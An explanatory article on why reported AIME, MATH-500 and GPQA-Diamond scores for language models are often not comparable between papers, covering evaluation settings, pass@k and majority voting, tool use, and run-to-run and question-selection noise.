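# Why reported AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond scores are often not comparable between papers

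## How AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond scores are produced

AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond are sets of exam questions used to measure how well language models solve math and science problems. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers give the model the questions and report the percentage it answers correctly. Readers then compare percentages from different papers. If a model trained with a new method scores 37% on AIME and one trained with an older method scored 31%, the new method looks better.

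Two scores are comparable only if they were measured the same way, and often they were not. Evaluators choose which file of questions to use, how to word the prompt, how much randomness to allow in the model's output, how long that output may be, how to extract the answer, and how many times to repeat the test. Two groups that choose differently can report different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

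### The three tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly exam for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America sets it and uses it to pick candidates for the national olympiad. According to *AIME* (2026), a benchmark page by the evaluation company Vals AI, the exam has fifteen questions of increasing difficulty, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the median human score is 4 to 6 correct. The exam comes in two versions a year, so "AIME 2024" or "AIME 2025" in a paper normally means thirty questions. Whole-number answers are easy to check, and each year's new questions cannot have been in the training data of earlier models.

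MATH-500 usually means a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 with 12,500 competition problems and their worked solutions. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI wanted more of those problems for training, so they held back only these 500 of the 5,000 test problems for testing. The answers are free-form, such as fractions, intervals or algebraic expressions.

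David Rein and seven co-authors created GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark". Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry and have four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. The Diamond subset contains the 198 hardest questions. Rein and colleagues wanted material for experiments on how people can supervise a system whose answers they cannot easily verify, rather than a way to rank models.

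AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond are popular because they fit the old recipe for a reasoning test. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes that recipe as text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can do within hours and do better than the model. OpenAI put AIME and GPQA-Diamond at the front of its September 2024 announcement of o1, a model that writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek used all three tests to present its R1 model in January 2025, and others followed.

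Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, listed every test that eleven developers highlighted in announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 tests, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. AIME 2025 ranked first by the number of developers and releases that used it, followed by GPQA-Diamond in second place, AIME 2024 in fifth and MATH in eleventh. Even so, AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. Models from different companies therefore have few reported scores in common, and a large share of those come from the thirty school problems in AIME 2025 and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

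### One question, from file to score

The first question on the first 2024 AIME exam is about Aya, who walks nine kilometres every morning and stops at a coffee shop on the way. Including the coffee stop, the outing takes four hours at a certain speed and 2 hours 24 minutes at 2 km/h faster. The solver must find how many minutes it takes at 0.5 km/h above the first speed. The first speed is 2.5 km/h and the coffee stop lasts 24 minutes, so the outing takes 204 minutes at 3 km/h.

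A tester starts with a file of questions and answers, usually one that someone else typed up and put online. Typing up an exam involves decisions, such as what to do with the diagrams that accompany a few AIME questions. Vals AI leaves them out because the text contains everything a solver needs. Copies of a file can also differ in their wording and occasionally in the answer key.

An evaluation harness is software that sends the questions to the model, collects the responses and scores them. Two common ones are lm-evaluation-harness and LightEval. The harness puts the question about Aya's walk into a prompt template, the fixed text around each question that tells the model how to state its answer. Vals AI's template for AIME reads "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}", followed by the question. The \boxed{} typesetting command makes the answer easy to find.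 Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) uses a different template, which asks for a clear and concise solution and includes a solved integral as an example. The chat template then surrounds the prompt with special tokens that mark the user's turn and the model's turn in the format the model was trained on.

A model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favors high-scoring tokens, because a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the two best tokens differ in score by 1, the model picks the better one 2.7 times as often at temperature 1, 5.3 times as often at 0.6, and about 28 times as often at 0.3. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A second setting, top-p, restricts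 the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes the most improbable tokens. Above temperature 0 the answer also depends on the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so the model may solve a problem with one seed and make an algebra mistake with another.

The tester also sets an output limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In Vals AI's AIME results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged about 10,700 tokens per question and OpenAI's small open model GPT OSS 20B about 37,300. If the harness cuts the model off before it has boxed its answer, there is usually nothing to mark and the question counts as wrong. Many current models can answer with or without this long working, and the choice can affect the score more than anything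 else. Claude Opus 4.5 got 95.42% of the AIME questions right with it and 76.88% without.

The next step is answer extraction, which finds the final answer inside the full response. The grader, a rule or model, then decides whether the extracted answer matches the key. For AIME, the grader compares two whole numbers, so it marks a response to the walk problem wrong if the final box contains "3.4 hours", even though that is the correct time. For GPQA-Diamond, it compares letters. MATH-500 answers are harder to grade because one half can appear as 0.5, as 1/2 or as a typesetting command, and the grader has to recognise all three.

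These graders check only the final answer, not the reasoning. In one example from Vals AI, the problem asks for the sum of three trigonometric terms. The response uses a sound method and gets three numbers, roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but adds them up to "approximately 8" instead of 9. Its boxed answer is therefore 11 instead of 12, and it gets no credit.

One pass of a model over every question of a test, with one answer per question, is a run. A single run of AIME 2024 gives a whole number of right answers out of thirty, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond a question is worth half a point and on MATH-500 a fifth of a point. Because another run with another seed would give another count, testers who can afford it repeat the run and average. What they are after is pass@1: the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions.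 Nobody can observe that probability directly. The average accuracy of k runs estimates it, and avg@k is the name for that estimate:

avg@k = right answers in all k runs ÷ (k × number of questions)

If the model solves Aya's problem in six runs out of eight, the problem counts as 0.75 of a correct answer. Vals AI runs each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 questions together, which makes 480 answers, and reports one figure for both years. Artificial Analysis uses only the thirty questions from 2025, so the two companies' "AIME" scores come from different sets of questions. Papers commonly label a column "pass@1" whether its scores come from one run or 64. Two other measures, pass@k (at least one of k answers is right) and majority vote (the most frequent of k answers is right), usually give higher scores.

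### The settings in published work

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Eight of its rows show the range of settings.

| Model | Trained further from | Temperature | Top-p | Output limit (tokens) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
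| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 32 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| STILL-3-1.5B-preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
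| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

Groups that started from DeepSeek's small model mostly kept DeepSeek's temperature, top-p and output limit, but they differ in the number of runs. Some of the other differences also have a reason. For example, the limits of about 3,000 tokens exist because the Qwen2.5-Math models, as released, handle only short texts. Hochlehnert and colleagues also set a short limit, 4,096 tokens, when they re-tested such models.

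OpenThinker-32B and LIMO start from the same model, but the difference in their scores may not reflect training alone, because one score is an average of five runs at temperature 0.7 and the other comes from a single greedy run. The same goes for LIMR and Oat-Zero-7B. Papers also use different harnesses: lm-evaluation-harness, LightEval, evalchemy, evalscope, and programs that individual groups wrote themselves.

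Recent papers do not all follow the same procedure. Three from the second half of 2026 use the tests as a secondary check of whether a model can still reason after being changed for another purpose. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are about safety training. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) is about quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

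| Paper | Models | Tests, as labelled | Given with the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (August) | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA | AIME: mean and standard deviation of 8 runs; GPQA: accuracy on 448 questions |
| Chen and colleagues (October) | Qwen3 4B and 8B; DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B and 8B | AIME24, MATH500, GPQA | pass@1 |
| Athmaram and colleagues (November) | mainly Qwen3-4B | MATH, GPQA | temperatures 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0; top-p 0.95; share of responses that reached the output limit |

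"GPQA" refers to two different question sets here. Zhu and colleagues used a set of 448 questions, while Chen and colleagues evidently used the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Chen and colleagues report 52.27% for the untreated Qwen3-4B, which matches 828 correct answers out of 1,584, or eight runs of 198 questions. Eight runs of 448 questions could not produce that percentage.

By the same arithmetic, eight runs of thirty AIME questions make 240 answers, and all 32 scores for the untreated models and competing methods are multiples of 1/240, allowing for rounding errors. The four scores for the paper's own method (72.47, 74.75, 51.83 and 48.50) are not, so they must come from a different number of runs or a different way of averaging. The decimals alone don't show which. The AIME column therefore seems to mix two procedures, though there may be an innocent reason.

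A model's score can depend heavily on how the grader treats responses that reach the output limit. Athmaram and colleagues reduced Qwen3-4B to three bits per weight and sampled it at its makers' recommended temperature of 0.6. On MATH, 89% of the responses reached the limit. The model scores 23.7% if the grader credits answers that appear before the limit, but the same responses score 9.5% if every response that reached it counts as wrong.

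Scores for commercial models can also depend on how refusals are counted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses many science questions as a precaution against misuse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond when another Claude model answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Both figures are correct, but the first describes what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the second describes Claude Fable 5 by itself.

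Developers' own tables can mix procedures too. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*, the scores for Google's models use default sampling settings and are averaged over "multiple trials" for the smaller tests, while most scores for rival models come from those models' developers.

### Scores near the ceiling

The strongest models score close to the maximum on all three tests. When Vals AI stopped running AIME on new models in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, ahead of GPT 5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 96.88%. For the 2026 exam, the best score in LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, a list of scores gathered from elsewhere, was 99.2 in November, with the harness and the evaluator both marked "not recorded". Vals AI had retired MATH-500 in January, with Gemini 3 Pro on top at 96.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and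 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% in October 2026. Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI warned in 2025 that small gains on it do not show a meaningful difference between models.

These gaps look small when counted in questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads on AIME by six answers out of 480, and eleven models behind it are within 1.5 points of each other, or seven answers. The top three models on MATH-500 (96.4, 96.2 and 96.0%) are each one question apart, and the one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA-Diamond is about two questions. A marketing department could still truthfully say that the AIME leader makes 40% fewer errors than the runner-up, because it got 9 answers wrong and the runner-up got 15 wrong.

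Small differences in procedure matter more when scores are close to 100%. If one model scores 30% on GPQA-Diamond and another 70%, four questions on which the harness failed to find the answer don't affect which model ranks higher. If the models score 96.3% and 95.3%, four such questions are worth two points, which is enough to reverse the order. Chance variation shrinks near 100%, because a model that solves almost every question on every run has few results that can change. Answer-key errors, output limits that are slightly too low and refusals don't decrease in the same way, so they cause a growing share of the answers still marked wrong.

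Small open models score far below that ceiling, which is the main reason researchers still use the same tests to compare training methods. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.4% of AIME 2024 and 33.26% of GPQA, the latter not far above guessing. Chen and colleagues' models ranged from about 36% to 75% on AIME 2024. Scores like these leave room for a training method to raise or lower them. The tests also take little compute, since eight runs of AIME total 240 short problems, and years of earlier papers provide scores for comparison.

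Even when scores have plenty of room to rise, the differences between them can be small. After training on reasoning data, Zhu and colleagues' 3B model went from 4.2% to 5.8% on AIME 2024, a gain of about half a question, with standard deviations between runs of 2.4 and 3.5 points. They claim only that the model's reasoning was largely preserved, which a difference this small can support.

Ranking methods requires more precise scores. Chen and colleagues report that their method, Beacon, has the best average reasoning score on Qwen3-4B across four tests, 78.02 against 77.18 for the closest competitor, ThinkSafe. The two methods are 0.02 points apart on GPQA and less than two questions apart on MATH-500, and ThinkSafe is ahead by about a quarter of a question on AIME 2024. Beacon's higher average comes from the fourth test, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, where it leads by nearly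 four points. Without GSM8K, ThinkSafe has the higher average, 73.55 against 73.37, but that gap is no more reliable a basis for ranking the two methods than the first.

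## Single answers, repeated attempts and majority votes

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) gives three scores for the model o1 on the 2024 AIME, any of which could be reported as "AIME accuracy". The model averaged 74% with one answer per question. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question, and 93% when OpenAI used a trained scoring function to pick the best of 1,000.

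The first score is pass@1, and a single run can land far from it. For a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists single AIME 2024 runs ranging from 56.7% to 80.0%, with an average of 69.2% over 64 runs. The other two scores, like pass@k, measure something different from pass@1.

### Repeated attempts

Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, eight independent answers are all wrong with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The question therefore has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of about 0.90.

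In practice nobody knows the 25%. The tester samples n answers to the question, counts the c correct ones, and estimates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where k is the number of attempts allowed (no more than n) and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) counts every group of k answers that the tester could pick from the n, and C(n−c, k) counts the groups that contain only wrong answers. With 16 answers, 4 of them correct, there are 12,870 groups of eight and 495 of them are all wrong, so the estimate is 0.96. Another 16 answers might include only 2 correct ones, which gives 0.77. Over many such samples the estimates average out to the true 0.90, because every group of eight is a fair sample of eight attempts. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased.

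Estimating pass@k by putting c/n, the observed share of correct answers, into 1 − (1−p)ᵏ in place of the true probability p gives a result that is too low on average. If one answer in eight is right, this method gives a pass@8 of 0.66, although one of the eight attempts succeeded. The unbiased formula, which reduces to c/n for k = 1, comes from a 2021 paper on code generation by Mark Chen and others at OpenAI. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models for math, uses this formula and usually computes pass@1 from 32 answers per question.

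Pass@k makes sense for code, since a programmer can run eight candidate programs against tests and keep one that works. On an exam, picking the right answer from eight requires the answer key. Random guessing on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, would give an expected pass@8 of 90%. Guessing hardly helps on AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers, but a large k can still give a high score to a model that is usually wrong. A model with a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt would have an expected pass@32 of 96.6%.

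*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November release of a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), reports almost exactly that figure for AIME 2026. Its score of 96.7%, or 29 of 30 questions, is clearly labelled pass@32. Without the label, it would look close to the scores of the best commercial models. The developer has a reasonable motive for using pass@k here, because later training by trial and error can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces.

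A large k also hides differences between models. The same table gives pass@1 and pass@8 for LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which the AliceAI model leads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base by 8.5 points on pass@1 (60.4 against 51.9) but only 0.8 on pass@8. The two models tie at 96.7 on AIME 2026, which doesn't show how often either is right on the first attempt.

Allowing more attempts doesn't make the score steadier. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check its own reasoning. They drew 128 answers from it for each AIME 2024 question and split them into 16 groups of eight. Across the groups, pass@1 averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, while pass@8 averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

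Both figures use the same 240 answers per group, but pass@1 averages 240 marks, while pass@8 averages only thirty, one yes or no for each question. A question that the model solves 8% of the time has a 49% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and that one result changes pass@8 by 3.3 points. A question that the model solves three times in four is almost certain to be solved at least once, so pass@8 would be very stable on an easy test, but AIME has too many hard questions for it to be stable for a small model.

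This noise also affects the paper's main results. Xu and colleagues tested their model with and without its written self-criticism. Pass@1 was 27.9% both ways, but pass@8 was 56.7% with the criticism and 63.3% without it, a difference of two questions that chance could easily produce. Applying the formula to all 128 answers would give a steadier estimate, because it averages over every possible group of eight instead of using one.

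*Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reports a similar case, though with only three groups of runs. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 33.3%, 35.0% and 34.2% on AIME 2025 by avg@4, and 46.7%, 50.0% and 56.7% by pass@4. The paper's method, STAIR, beats its comparison condition by 4.8 points on avg@4, with standard deviations below 0.6. On pass@4 it leads by 1.9 points with standard deviations of 2.3, so the experiment shows a clear advantage only on avg@4.

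### Majority votes and best-of-n

A majority vote, often written cons@k for "consensus", submits the most frequent of k answers. Best-of-n submits the answer that a scoring model rates highest among n. Neither method uses the answer key, so a customer could get answers this way by paying for the extra samples. OpenAI's 93% score took 1,000 answers per question. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of samples as a level of compute that the provider chooses, and points out that users pay for every token, including those they never see.

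Best-of-n can never score higher than pass@n, because the scoring model can only pick from the n sampled answers. The gap between the two depends on how well the scoring model identifies correct answers. The result of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, as the earlier question shows.

| Measure | Situation | Chance of credit |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | right answer 25% of the time | 0.25 |
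| pass@8 | the same | 0.90 |
| Vote over 64 | fifteen wrong answers, each 5% of the time | nearly 1 |
| Vote over 64 | one wrong answer 40% of the time, the rest scattered | about 0.06 |

A vote over many samples therefore pushes each question toward full credit or none. It raises the total score when the model often gets many questions wrong but its wrong answers to each one vary. Voting suits AIME well because wrong answers can spread across a thousand possible values. On a four-option test, a right answer that comes up 25% of the time can at best tie, because the three wrong options share the other 75% and at least one of them must be as common as the right one.

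OpenAI's appendix gives single-answer and majority-vote scores for both AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3% on AIME, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o, an older model that solved few AIME questions, gained slightly more on GPQA-Diamond (5.5 points) than on AIME (4.1), since voting doesn't help on questions that a model rarely answers correctly.

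The same table appears to misreport the majority-vote score of the earlier o1-preview on GPQA-Diamond as 78.3%, just ahead of o1. The o1-preview vote scores by subject correspond to 14 of 19 biology questions, 56 of 93 in chemistry and 77 of 86 in physics, which total 147 of 198, or 74.2%. The subject scores for o1 total 155, or 78.3%. If the 78.3% is in the wrong column, voting added about one point for each model and o1 stayed ahead.

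On AIME 2024, choosing between single-answer and majority-vote scores can reverse a ranking. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports both for several models, including R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | pass@1 | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| OpenAI o1 (September 2024) | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |
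| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 |

OpenAI's o1 scores higher than R1-Zero on single answers but lower by majority vote. Similarly, the 7-billion-parameter model is 14 points behind its larger sibling on single answers but ahead by majority vote. Both majority-vote leads are only one question (26 against 25, and 25 against 24), so the models are better described as level on that measure. The 14-point gap on single answers is much harder to attribute to chance. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* changes R1-Zero's pass@1 score from 71.0% to 77.9%, which would put it ahead of o1 on single answers too.

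DeepSeek labelled its columns properly, but labels can get lost when others copy the numbers. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of medical uses, reports an "accuracy" of 86.7% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek's tables, R1's pass@1 is 79.8% and 86.7% is R1-Zero's majority-vote score, so the survey's figure apparently comes from both a different model and a different measure.

OpenAI's announcement also uses its most favorable AIME score to support its opening claim that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on the exam. That score, 13.9 out of 15, came from ranking 1,000 answers per question. With a single answer per question, o1 averaged 11.1.

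### The Grok 3 chart

xAI announced its Grok 3 model in February 2025. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) states that the reasoning version, Grok 3 (Think), scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The label cons@64 means the score comes from a vote over 64 answers to each problem. The announcement also gives a score of 95.8% on AIME 2024 for the smaller Grok 3 mini, without specifying the measure in that sentence.

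An OpenAI employee objected on X that the chart compared these scores with a single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that o3-mini scored 86.6% on AIME 2025, a figure from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent math contests. The article gives single-answer scores of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for Grok 3 mini, both below o3-mini's. Majority voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, or nearly five questions.

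Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's o1 chart did use solid bars for pass@1 and a shaded extension for the majority vote over 64 samples. But that chart compared o1 with OpenAI's own GPT-4o, and the appendix gave both measures for both models. In xAI's chart, the rival model had no voted score to compare with Grok's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok*, called the charts "more or less cheating", but accepted that they did not amount to lying.

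xAI's case is better on the 2024 exam. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024 and GPQA in its usual mode, before any extra computation. The chart was misleading about AIME 2025 in particular, where the apparent lead depended on the vote. Nobody in the dispute produced a voted score for o3-mini, so it didn't settle which model would win if both could vote.

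### Answers found with a code tool

Some developers let the model write and run programs while it works on a question. The result can still be a true pass@1, with one answer per question and no voting, so readers can't tell from the label whether the model had a tool.

An AIME 2024 problem shows how a code tool changes what a model has to do. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of hers are drawn and the grand prize if all four are. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Someone solving it by hand counts 90 draws that match exactly two of her numbers, 24 that match three and 1 that matches all four, so the probability is 1/115. A model with a code tool can list all 210 possible draws and count the winners. It still has to turn the question into a correct program, but it no longer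 needs the counting argument and can't make arithmetic mistakes.

AIME scores obtained with and without tools measure different abilities. Both abilities are useful, and a customer may care only about the answer, but human contestants take AIME without calculators. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* states that R1 cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators, so comparing its AIME score with that of a model running Python would mix the effect of the tool with the difference between the models.

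Tools can add more points than most of the training methods that papers compare. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, Scientific American reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several agents working together. The multi-agent service also includes research tools, so the 19-point rise from 25.4% to 44.4% reflects both the tools and the extra attempts.

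## How far a score moves by chance

The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model in the same family as DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model, also changes a lot from run to run. *Evaluation is All You Need* also lists 64 runs of this smaller model on AIME 2024. The question file, prompt, temperature and hardware stayed the same, and only the random numbers used in sampling changed.

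| Correct answers out of 30 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 20.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Number of runs | 2 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The average score is 31.2%. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run falls from the average, is 5.9 points. An evaluator who ran the test only once could, without making a mistake, have published 20.0% or 43.3%.

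### Sampling noise and question selection

The spread in the table is sampling noise, the variation between runs of one model on the same questions. Averaging enough runs would make this noise negligible, but the average would still describe only thirty problems. A different thirty problems of the same kind would have given a different score. This uncertainty is question-selection error, and it matters whenever someone reads an AIME score as a measure of how good a model is at competition math.

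Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, separates the two by treating the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. If a test has n questions and the score is an average of k runs, then

variance of the score = mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (k × n) + var(pᵢ) / n

The first term is sampling noise, which is largest for questions the model solves half the time and zero for questions it always or never solves. The second term depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty for the model. Adding runs reduces only the first term, while adding questions reduces both.

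For a single run on n questions, the variances from sampling noise and question selection always add up to m(1 − m)/n, where m is the model's average score. Two models with the same average therefore have the same total error on one run, but the share from each source can differ widely. Suppose both average 50% on thirty questions. If one has an even chance on every question, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, all from sampling noise. If the other always solves fifteen of the questions and never solves the rest, it scores exactly 50% every time. But a different exam could easily have contained twelve or eighteen questions it can solve, so its score varies between exams with the same standard deviation of 9.1 points, all from question selection.

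DeepSeek's 1.5B model is between these extremes. At an average of 31.2%, the total error of one run is √(0.312 × 0.688 / 30), or 8.5 points. Removing the 5.9 points of sampling noise leaves √(8.5² − 5.9²), or about 6.1 points, from question selection. Averaging 64 runs cuts the sampling noise to 5.9/√64, or 0.7 points, but does not reduce the error from question selection. The 64-run average therefore has a margin of error of about 12 points either way as a measure of performance on AIME-like problems in general.

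The same calculation works for the other DeepSeek models in the paper and for GPQA-Diamond. All figures in this table are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024: sampling noise, one run | AIME 2024: question selection | GPQA-Diamond: sampling noise, one run | GPQA-Diamond: question selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 7B | 6.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
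| 14B | 5.2 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 32B | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

GPQA-Diamond scores vary much less by chance than AIME scores because GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. Repeated runs also remove most of the GPQA-Diamond error for the two smaller models, probably because they partly guess on many questions and so have a middling chance of getting each one right. With enough runs, the 1.5B model's error falls from 3.5 points to 1.6 on GPQA-Diamond, but only from 8.5 to 6.1 on AIME.

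Scores on consecutive exams suggest that question-selection errors of 6 points are realistic. From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, the 64-run averages fell from 31.2% to 23.7% for the 1.5B model, from 54.4% to 40.0% for the 7B, from 69.2% to 52.0% for the 14B and from 71.8% to 56.6% for the 32B. With errors of that size, scores on two random draws of thirty questions would typically differ by about 9 points. Chance in the choice of questions may not fully explain the drops, because the 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data.

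Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) covers AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, with five runs for each model, and shows large differences in scores between years. Most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. The organizers include easy and hard problems every year, which should make the exams more alike than random draws of problems would be, but the yearly results give little sign that this removes much of the error.

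### How much averages vary

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The low end agrees with the DeepSeek runs. The high end is more than independent sampling can produce, because the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points on thirty questions, and the maximum is lower on longer tests. Either something else varied between those runs or the range is some other measure of spread. Elsewhere, the paper reports standard deviations of 3.6 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, which is what sampling should give.

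They recommend at least 30 runs for tests as small as AIME. In their re-evaluation of published training methods, they used 10 runs for AIME and three for MATH-500, calling 10 a "practical compromise" given the computing required. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the average of 30 runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 points and the average of 10 runs has one of 1.9. The difference between two 10-run averages then has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two equally good models will often appear to differ by two or three points.

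Averages of five or eight runs are still quite noisy. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that even two sets of five independent runs can look different. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's average over eight runs (avg@8) on AIME 2024 was 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% under three evaluation seeds. On AIME 2025, the same seeds gave 35.4%, 36.7% and 37.9%, so the seed with the lowest score on one exam had the highest on the other. A seed that gives a high score on one exam is no more likely to give a high score on another.

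Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, repeated the check with 32 answers per question, evaluating three fixed models on AIME 2024 with three seeds each. The untrained model scored 32.5%, 33.5% and 34.0%. The standard deviations for the three models were between 0.7 and 1.2 points, close to the predicted 5.9/√32 = 1.0. The paper therefore treats differences of a point or less on a thirty-question test as noise.

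Training also adds randomness, which repeated tests of one finished model don't measure. Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model three more times with an identical recipe, and the new models' avg@32 scores on AIME 2024 were 46.0%, 46.2% and 42.6%, compared with 44.6% for the original. A paper that trains one model and evaluates it many times can therefore measure that model's score precisely but still misestimate the training method's average score by a few points.

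Reporting the best of several runs makes noise look like a gain. The best scores in six consecutive groups of ten DeepSeek runs were 40.0%, 43.3%, 43.3%, 36.7%, 36.7% and 36.7%. These average 39.4%, eight points above the model's real average. In theory, the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which for this model is 9.1 points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond.

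A researcher can publish an inflated score without intending to mislead. Suppose they save ten versions of a model during training, run AIME once on each and publish the highest score. If the versions are equally good, the published score is about nine points too high. The researcher can remove this bias by testing the chosen version again with new seeds and reporting the new result instead.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

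Averaging reduces noise only if the runs are independent. A second run with the same seed, questions and settings uses the same random numbers, so it should reach the same answers. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output, but the two runs still share most of their randomness.

*Evaluation is All You Need* describes an experiment with 16 randomly chosen seeds, each used for 16 runs on each of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. That made 48 series of runs for each model. For the 1.5B model, all 16 runs gave the same score in 37 of the series, and in the other 11 the score stayed the same from the second run onward.

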